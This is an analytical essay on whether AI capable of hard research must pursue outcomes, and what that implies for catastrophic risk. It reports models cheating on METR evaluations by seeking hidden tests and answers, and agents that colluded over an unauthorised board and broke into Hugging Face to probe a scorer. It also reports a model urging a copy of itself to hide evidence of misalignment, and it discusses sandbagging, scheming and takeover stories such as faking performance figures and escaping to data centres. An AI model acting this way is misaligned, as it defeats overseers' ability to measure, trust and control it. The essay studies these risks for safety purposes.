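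Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In a blog post about the research, they wrote that as tasks get harder, failures are increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment. They make an exception for training that rewards the wrong thing, which could produce consistent errors even in a very capable model. They don't think the tasks in their experiments had this problem.

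In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM argued that the paper's definition of incoherence makes its result uninteresting, because a model with a variance of 0.001 and negligible bias would count as almost completely incoherent but could still be extremely capable. He also thought the results on model size were mixed at best. For example, on four of five groups of questions, the errors of Google's Gemma 3 models became less incoherent as the models got larger.

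One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether a model makes the same error each time it tries a task. He agreed that they had overstated some of the implications, particularly for superintelligence. Another defended the main conclusion. He said that if a powerful model's errors were nearly all variance, any bad goals it pursued would differ between copies and wouldn't last, which would be much safer than a consistent bad goal.

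His defence is reasonable for harm that requires many copies to work together over a long time. But an agent could pursue one wrong outcome very persistently in one run and a different one in the next. The measure would count these errors as incoherent because they differed between runs, even though each run was highly goal-directed. If a single run could do serious damage, the variation between runs would not make the agent much safer.

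The finding about length is the most solid, although another critic suggested a different explanation for it. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify several answers to a question, while a short one can justify only one or two. The variation in answers would then come partly from the questions, rather than entirely from a failure in the model's reasoning.

None of this contradicts the claim that hard research requires pursuing outcomes. That claim is about systems that succeed, and it implies that they will notice when they have gone off course and correct themselves. Hägele and colleagues studied how models fail. Their results suggest that models in 2025 often could not recover this way on longer tasks, which fits with how rarely they completed large projects.

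Correction can also come from outside the model. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several attempts at the same question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, so with ten attempts it was a tenth as large. A proof checker does something similar by rejecting every failed proof. Both methods require that the model can start over, which a laboratory agent can't do once it has used up its only sample.

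### Time horizons and cheating

The usual measure of how long a task AI can handle is the 50 per cent time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit research group. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR estimates it by giving the model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and about a day. eWeek, in *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), stresses that the time horizon isn't how long the model can run. A model might finish a ten-hour task in twenty minutes.

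If Barnett and Gillen's claim is right, models will get better at finding ways round obstacles as horizons get longer, including ways that nobody wanted. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model sought information about the hidden tests used to evaluate its work. In another, it obtained hidden code that showed the expected answer.

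Cheating makes a time horizon hard to interpret. Suppose a model attempts twenty tasks that each take a person ten hours. It solves eight honestly, cheats on eight and fails four. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 per cent, so its horizon is below ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 per cent. If the tester discards the cheating attempts, the rate is eight out of twelve, or 67 per cent. METR tried all three methods on the real results.

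| How METR counted cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR judged from other test results and the general trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

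The 270-hour figure is poor evidence that the model can carry out seven weeks of research. Finding a hidden answer may take much less skill than working it out, and unsolved scientific problems have no stored answer to find. The cheating is better evidence that the model can get past a deliberate obstacle to reach a result, because the testers had hidden their answers to stop models from using them.

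METR also warns that the wording of a task and the surrounding prompts can change how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol's high rate may not hold in other settings.

Most research has no automatic scorer, so a result has to satisfy people who know the field. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

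Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but the agents in them overcame one engineering obstacle after another and still didn't produce research that the experts would accept. This is consistent with Barnett and Gillen's claim, because they say that pursuing outcomes is necessary for hard research, not that it is sufficient. The agents also had a much vaguer target than a set of tests, and an agent can work persistently towards something that only resembles what its users want.

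### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to do this. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

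About 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, wrote in a summary of the report that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept it.

The attack first looked like an attempt to steal the answers, and The Decoder described it that way when covering OpenAI's initial account. But METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked. If that is right, the break-in was a step in a longer effort. The agents apparently went to Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, much as Hodgkin and Huxley studied squid to learn how nerves work.

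This is close to what Barnett and Gillen would predict. The agents met an obstacle, decided for themselves what they needed to learn, and kept going after their early attempts failed. They also acted well outside the problem they were given. The scorer was part of the world, so learning about it became worthwhile, contrary to Simon's hope that an AI with a well-defined problem would have no reason to consider anything else.

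The case is weaker evidence about AI systems that do science because the test was about hacking. Breaking into computers was close to the agents' assigned task, although they were not supposed to target real companies. An agent assigned to grow cell cultures might never try to break into computers. The investigators also had only six days and depended on OpenAI for access.

About 500 of the agents didn't join in. Some may have had no occasion to, but at least one decided against it after concluding that another agent's actions were malicious. If the agents all ran on the same model, the difference must have come from what each had seen and done, which would support MacDermott's view that context determines which goals a system pursues. It would also mean that testing a few copies of a model might not reveal how a thousand of them will behave.

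### What the agents were pursuing

The simplest explanation is that the agents were aiming for a high score. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence. A reader replied that the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their task, using secrecy and attempts to influence the scorer as means to that end. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating fits the same explanation, since the hidden tests and answers it went after were directly tied to its score.

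Poor instructions are another possible explanation. A person told only to make a program pass its tests might reasonably think any method will do. METR's remark about wording suggests that clearer instructions would prevent some cheating. But METR (2025) had earlier read the reasoning that models write out before they act, and found that the models knew their users wouldn't want them to cheat and did it anyway. Misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, at least in those cases.

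The agents might also have been imitating people. Language models are trained on a lot of text about hackers, cheats and teams working against a deadline, and an agent in a hacking test may behave like one of them. Imitation could explain why the model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment went after useless keys. It explains less well why agents spent days working on an unfamiliar scorer. Nobody had written down the right responses for them to copy, so they would have had to imitate how people pursue a goal, and doing that is itself a way of pursuing a goal.

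The most worrying explanation is that the agents had a goal that existed before the task and would have continued after it. For instance, an agent that wanted influence might want high scores so that its developers would keep using it. But an agent that wanted only the score would have behaved the same way. If both kinds of agent were equally likely to join the attack, the attack is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

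To tell them apart, researchers would have to look at situations where the explanations make different predictions.

| What the agent is doing | If nobody will score the work | If the instructions clearly forbid the shortcut | In a later, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing the score | It has no reason to take the shortcut | It takes the shortcut if this still seems to pay | It pursues the new score |
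| Following poor instructions | It behaves as before | It mostly stops | It depends on the new wording |
| Imitating a character | It depends on the character | It does what the character would do | It may play a different character |
| Pursuing a lasting goal | It takes the shortcut if this serves the goal | It may comply only while somebody is watching | It returns to the same goal |

Several of these explanations could apply to the same agent. It might play the part of a determined hacker because its training rewarded high scores, and then go further than its developers wanted because nobody told it where to stop. The explanations call for different remedies. Clearer instructions would help an agent that has misunderstood its task, but would do little about one whose training has repeatedly rewarded successful cheating.

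### After the task ends

There is now strong evidence that AI systems persist in pursuing an outcome within a task. The Sokoban network took a longer route when researchers closed off the short one, and the Hugging Face agents worked for days on a problem they had largely set themselves. None of this evidence shows that an agent kept pursuing the same outcome after its task ended. Everitt and colleagues tested only goals given in the prompt, and METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on its abilities rather than its goals.

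A test for lasting goals would have to give the agent a chance to return to its old task by neglecting its new one. Suppose an agent spends Monday trying to make a program run faster. On Tuesday its operators tell it that the project is over and ask it to sort some documents, but it still has its notes from Monday and access to the program. If it neglects the documents to keep improving the program, its goal has lasted longer than the task. If it sorts the documents, the goal ended when it was supposed to, at least under conditions where the agent thought somebody might be watching.

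An agent could also fall somewhere in between. It might stop pursuing each task's outcome as soon as the task ends, but approach every new task by looking for the easiest way to a high score. Christiano's prediction about reward could come true in this form. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily have any long-term plans, but its developers would face the same problem in every project they gave it.

OpenAI told METR about some incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol that are harder to explain as attempts to score well on a single task. In some of them, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. A model might do this to protect a goal that it expected its developers to remove, or because it had cheated and didn't want to lose credit for the work. METR's short description of the incidents doesn't show which explanation is more likely.

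METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, since worse tendencies would probably have come to light in the same way. It also said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because ordinary tests before release can't show whether models are better behaved or have learned not to get caught. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate what "motives" lay behind the most serious ones and how training produced them.

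## From outcome-directed research to catastrophe

An AI that kept looking for a cancer cure until it found one would be doing what its makers built it to do. Barnett and Gillen need four further premises to get from such persistence to a catastrophe: training leaves the AI with a goal its makers didn't intend, that goal gives it a reason to seize power, it can't satisfy the goal harmlessly, and people can't stop it from pursuing the goal. Someone can accept everything they say about hard research and still reject any of these premises.

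### How training leaves the goal open

The same behaviour can come from different combinations of beliefs and goals. For example, the puzzle-solving AI leaves its checker alone only because it wrongly believes that hacking won't work. Suppose it is stuck on a puzzle. A successful hack is worth 10 points to it, a failed one is worth −1, and giving up is worth 0. This table compares it with an AI that objects to cheating.

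| The AI in training | Expected value of hacking in training | Expected value once it knows that hacking works nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks hacking works one time in twenty and doesn't mind cheating | −0.45 | 8.9 |
| Knows hacking works nine times in ten and dislikes cheating by 12 points | −3.1 | −3.1 |

Trainers who see only behaviour can't tell these two AIs apart, because neither has hacked. Once the AI they have learns more about the checker, its behaviour will show which one it is.

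An instrumental goal can also become terminal. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that learns to run a factory. Influence over the employees helps it do this, and it may come to value power over people slightly for its own sake. Suppose its goal gives 95 per cent of the weight to output and 5 per cent to influence, and that on an ordinary day each has a value of 1, for a total score of 1. If the AI could later gain a hundred times as much influence by letting the factory close, that option would score 5. The small part of the goal would then dominate because it had become much easier to satisfy. This would not happen if extra influence soon stopped adding value.

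Goals may also shift while the AI is working. Barnett and Gillen describe a puzzle-solving AI that reads the aim of each puzzle and adopts it as its terminal goal. During a much longer task, it comes across text that looks a little like a puzzle description and starts pursuing whatever the text describes. Training would not have removed this flaw if every such text in training really was a puzzle description.

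Barnett and Gillen expect very capable AIs to protect their terminal goals, since an AI that lets a goal change is less likely to achieve it. But in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, an AI's goals might keep drifting even after it becomes very capable.

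Barnett and Gillen stress that any one of these failures is enough to make an AI misaligned. If there were six independent ways to fail, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance of at least one failure would be 74 per cent. But the failures may not be independent, and some may be too small to matter.

### Goals that came apart from training

Researchers have shown in simple environments that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) recalls two examples from 2022. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Rohin Shah and colleagues described an agent that learned to chop down trees as fast as possible in places with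 plenty of them. In new environments, it destroyed the forest it depended on.

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from such cases. The agents were very simple, and he expects systems with broader training to misgeneralise less. He points out that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to hoard keys and ignore the chests. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would consider the plan in a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

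Later evidence suggests that a model's answers to such questions are a poor guide to its behaviour. The model Arghal and colleagues tested sometimes went after useless keys. METR found models cheating when they knew their users would object, which shows that a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

But Thorstad is right that no known example of misgeneralisation comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe. The model that picked up useless keys nearly always went on to reach its goal. Cheating by recent agents is more serious, but it may not be misgeneralisation, because their training may have rewarded it. In an older case of that kind, an agent was rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Better rewards might have prevented this, but Barnett and Gillen are mainly concerned with goals that go wrong even if the rewards are right.

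### How wrong a goal has to be

An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned on some definitions, as Thorstad notes, but it wouldn't be a threat. He thinks the argument for catastrophe needs a much larger error. The AI might give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that the gains it could realistically make would outweigh the harm to people.

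Barnett and Gillen agree that some errors are much worse than others. Suppose an AI scores possible futures on a 100-point scale, and its scores are never more than 1 point from ours. Even if it could choose any future, its choice would be at most 2 points worse than the best one by our standards, because at worst it would overrate its own choice by a point and underrate the best one by a point.

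No such limit applies if the AI's goal leaves something out altogether. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that learns to value knowledge because its training rewarded it for finding things out. After taking over, it might build enormous instruments to study particular wavelengths of light from certain stars. If its goal gave no weight to human lives, it would have no reason to leave people the resources they need.

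It is hard to say whether training would leave such a gap. A language model trained on a large part of what people have written will have a concept of human welfare. The factory example shows how a system could have the right concept and still give it too little weight, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

### Whether most goals favour power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They considered agents that move between states of a simple world and collect a reward in each one. They proved that in many such worlds, most ways of assigning the rewards make it best for the agent to keep its options open.

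For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and settle permanently in one of three other states. It cares only about where it ends up, and the four states, including shutdown, have different rewards. There are 24 ways to distribute the same four rewards among the states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. With 99 other states instead of three, staying on would be best in 99 per cent of cases.

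Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as its average ability to get reward from then on:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for starting there, which the agent can't affect. The number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

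The theorem assumes that rewards depend on states, so it doesn't apply to Shah's twitching robot, whose utility depends on its actions. This assumption fits Barnett and Gillen's argument, which is about systems that pursue outcomes. But the theorem describes agents that choose perfectly, and Turner and colleagues left extending their theory to the behaviour of real, learned systems to future work.

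One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense. An agent with more power, in their sense, is better able to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save the whales.

One of his objections replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move freely between activities there, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If there are 97 states in Dreamland and three outside, entering Dreamland is best for 97 per cent of the ways to distribute the rewards. If the theorem predicts what real agents will do, we can make them safe by offering them Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that all these states amount to doing nothing, we can learn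 little about its choices by counting states, either here or in the original result about shutdown.

This is a strong objection to predicting an AI's behaviour by counting reward functions. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if someone rearranged them. Developers also don't pick rewards at random, so the proportion of reward functions that favour staying on is not the probability that a trained AI will resist shutdown.

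In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similarly cautious conclusion by a different method. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random, and asks which choices she is likely to make. He finds that she will tend to leave less to chance, to preserve her desires, and to favour choices that give her more choices later. He doesn't find a general tendency to seek survival, resources or better technology. Even the tendencies he does find may be weak, because he counts an option as favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be if all options were equally likely. With ten options, a 12 per cent chance is enough.

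Gallow also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. One might reply that wealth and power would cost a superintelligence very little. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply already assumes something about what Sia wants.

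These criticisms weaken Barnett and Gillen's argument less than they weaken a general claim about all possible minds, because a research AI's goals wouldn't be random. An AI trying to cure cancer would have uses for laboratories, money and computing power, and it couldn't finish the work if somebody switched it off. Whether it would take these things by force remains doubtful.

Thorstad illustrates this point with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. The argument for catastrophe requires an AI to want power so much, and care about people so little, that it would permanently disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, perhaps because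 they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Barnett and Gillen give a reason why an AI might go further than most states do. People can fight back, so an AI that expects a conflict has an incentive to disarm them before they can stop it. This is plausible if the AI's goals already conflict with ours and it thinks it can win, but an AI that shared Thorstad's scruples would have no such conflict to prepare for.

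### A goal large enough to cure cancer

An AI's only goal might be to finish one project. Gallow gives the example of an agent that aims only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. This agent has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the milk.

Barnett and Gillen reply that an AI that can cure cancer, unlike one that fetches milk, must have at least somewhat ambitious goals, and they expect those goals to have many components. Developers would have to make every component modest enough to be safe while leaving the AI ambitious enough for the work. If each of ten components independently had a 90 per cent chance of being safely limited, there would be only about a 35 per cent chance that all ten were.

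However, even a very large task can have a goal with an end. The Apollo Program, one of the largest engineering projects in history, had a definite aim, and it ended. A research AI could likewise pursue a cure for one cancer with great ingenuity and have no further goals once it succeeded. Barnett and Gillen's better point is that nobody knows how to ensure that training produces only such a goal.

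A limited goal could also keep an AI working for longer than its makers expect. If its goal is to maximise the chance that its cure works, it can always run another trial to raise its confidence, say from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. If its makers instead gave it the goal of being 99 per cent confident by a certain date, it would have a reason to stop, provided that training gave it the goal they intended.

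A limited goal doesn't prevent harm along the way either. The AI in Russell's story wants only a cure, and it does its damage before it finds one. Preventing this requires limits on the AI's methods as well as its goal. But an unlimited desire can be harmless if other desires outweigh it. A person may always want to know more about the stars and still be unwilling to hurt anyone to find out.

### Whether power would shift gradually

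Barnett and Gillen think an AI that escaped supervision could copy itself, run experiments to improve its abilities, and build wealth and influence. In one of their stories, it fakes the performance figures its overseers rely on, escapes to data centres around the world, and helps terrorist groups release biological weapons. They say such stories are too specific to be accurate, and offer them only to illustrate the kinds of strategy an AI might use.

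A commenter on the report objected that this conclusion seemed to assume a sudden jump from an AI that people can control to one that nobody can resist. If power shifted gradually, AI systems might do better for a long time by trading and compromising, because trying to take over the world is risky and a capable AI could get very rich by selling its work.

How strong this objection is depends on what AI systems can get peacefully. Suppose a group of them could lawfully obtain 60 per cent of the world's resources, while a takeover would give them everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If they cared only about the average amount they would get, they would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success was above 60 per cent. If they could lawfully obtain only 10 per cent, a chance above 10 per cent would be enough.

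One of the report's authors replied that their argument doesn't need a sudden jump. At first, misaligned AI systems would have to comply with human laws and controls, or seem to. Meanwhile, they could delay the research, gain people's trust and learn new skills until they could break the rules safely. He also thought that AI systems strong enough to take over together would have little reason to leave people a large share, when they could divide everything among themselves.

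The commenter answered that people would by then be too weak to be worth attacking, just as Jeff Bezos has no reason to rob a minimum-wage worker to protect his position. The commenter added that AI systems would want secure property rights because newer systems might outcompete them. Similarly, societies don't seize the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would worry about being next. Another participant thought that if people had nothing left to trade, AI systems might find it more profitable to mine their cities for raw materials than to employ them.

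*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* considers a gradual transition in which people keep something like property rights and the Earth is a protected zone. Its author still expects ordinary humans and most of their interests to die out within a few decades, though not confidently. By contrast, a participant in the discussion of *The Problem* guessed that having three years with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent would make a takeover about a third as likely.

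The gradual-power objection is a stronger reason to doubt a sudden, violent takeover than to expect people to stay in control. People might keep their savings but lose most of their influence. Barnett and Gillen don't count every such future as a catastrophe. One of them agreed that it would be extremely misleading to use the word for a world in which everyone was better off in every way.

### A similar conclusion from training

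Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Training AI agents to solve hard problems could lead to Scheming* (2024). An AI schemes if it hides its real aims from people so that it can pursue them later. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for this kind of deception.

Unlike Barnett and Gillen, Hobbhahn and colleagues start with how developers would train an AI for hard research. They expect hard problems to require a "science loop", in which the AI tries something, learns from the result and chooses its next step. Training an AI to succeed at this would encourage it to pursue a goal for a long time and to acquire whatever helps achieve it. If the AI also understood that it was an AI, and that people could test and retrain it, it might see that they would remove an unwanted goal if it revealed one, and that hiding the goal would therefore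 also help achieve it.

They are less pessimistic about stopping this, and can imagine both that preventing scheming will be extremely difficult and that simple techniques will be enough. Their argument relies on the same idea as Barnett and Gillen's, that hard problems require an AI to direct its own learning towards an outcome, so it is not independent support for theirs. But it adds an account of how ordinary training might produce the deception, which researchers can look for during training.

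### Putting probabilities on the premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith divides the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. Thorstad uses the same six in his critique. The final column gives the product of the estimates.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Chance that all the premises so far are true |
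|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity loses power altogether | 40% | 5.4% |
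| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was therefore about 5 per cent, and he later raised it to more than 10 per cent. The philosopher Leonard Dung makes a similar case in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, with four main premises and a later deadline of 2100.

The claim that hard research requires pursuing outcomes bears mainly on Carlsmith's first two premises. If it is true, anyone who wants an AI that can cure cancer will have to build one that plans and acts. But Barnett and Gillen differ from Carlsmith most on the next three premises. If each of those were raised to 90 per cent and the others left unchanged, Carlsmith's overall estimate would be 36 per cent. Someone could therefore be certain that research AI will be approximately consequentialist and still think a catastrophe fairly unlikely.

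### What developers should do

Barnett and Gillen doubt that oversight would be enough to make misaligned AI both safe and useful for hard research. They end their report with five requests to AI developers:

1. Stop trying to build powerful AI by behavioural training.
2. Stop using any AI that tries to escape or get round its overseers, except perhaps to study it with extreme care.
3. Stop using AI for research that people don't understand.
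4. Use extremely thorough controls, and leave an AI as few openings as possible.
5. Shut down any AI that could defeat its controls, even if it hasn't tried.

They don't expect developers to accept the first request. The second would apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The third would rule out a lot of impressive work, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, parts of which even Alpöge didn't fully understand. That request seems too strict for a proof that several independent programs have checked, but more reasonable for an experiment that could hurt somebody. The fifth makes sense only if developers can find out what an AI can do, which is difficult if the AI hides its abilities.

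If the claim about consequentialism is false, developers may be able to do hard research with tools that pursue no outcomes, and they should probably prefer those tools. But they would still have to worry about what people did with the results. Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger from superintelligence is that it will confer power and make dangerous technologies much easier to develop, whether or not an AI ever escapes human control. For example, a perfectly obedient system that could design a vaccine might also help somebody design a virus. He thinks some people dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

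The claim could also be true of some sciences and not others. Developers could then let AI work freely on formal proofs, while keeping people in charge of experiments and engineering. They would need to watch for projects that shifted from one kind of work to the other, such as a calculation that turned out to need new measurements.

### Having AI do alignment research

These possibilities matter most for alignment research. If an AI has to pursue outcomes to do this research, and pursuing outcomes makes it dangerous unless it is already aligned, people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before AI could safely help them. Yet Barnett and Gillen say they know of no way, without a safe and powerful AI, to stop a careless developer from releasing a misaligned one. They think people will need such an AI, but they don't offer a way to build it.

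Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. He wants to build what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that could safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. His main reason is that he doesn't think people will have enough time to make AI safe if they work on it alone while AI systems take over the work of making AI more powerful.

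He also argues that building an alignment MVP is no harder than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence without help, they could also build the MVP, and it would probably help them align the superintelligence sooner. If they couldn't, the MVP might still make alignment possible.

The disagreement is largely about whether AI will be good enough to help with alignment research before it is too dangerous to use. Carlsmith expects any AI that could escape human control to also be capable of excellent alignment research, partly because it would eventually need to align its own successors. If so, there would probably be a period when somebody had an AI that could do the research and still controlled it. But it doesn't follow that this period would be long. If an AI gained both abilities at about the same time, people might have only weeks to use it. Some critics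 doubt there would be any such period, because they think no AI could make real progress on alignment without already being catastrophically dangerous.

Even a capable AI might sabotage the research or sandbag, meaning deliberately perform below its ability. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work directly and judging the process that produced it. For example, somebody who can't follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because she knows that competent professors wrote it. Researchers often rely on evidence about the process when they judge each other's work, since they can usually assume that a colleague is trying to do it well. They would have much less reason to assume this about an AI.

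Carlsmith would therefore start with research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. AI systems could do a huge amount of this work, including tests of how well people can detect scheming and evaluate arguments they find hard to judge. The results would make it safer to automate the more conceptual work. Discouraging results could be evidence that people needed to slow down or look for other ways to improve human research.

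This plan fits well with the possibility that only some sciences require an AI to pursue outcomes in the real world. Barnett and Gillen expect alignment research to need new mathematics, large experiments and a lot of engineering. An AI could prove theorems about a proposed design without running anything in the real world, and people could check the proofs by computer. The experiments and engineering would give it many more opportunities to cause harm. Somebody would also have to decide whether the theorems described the kind of safety people want.
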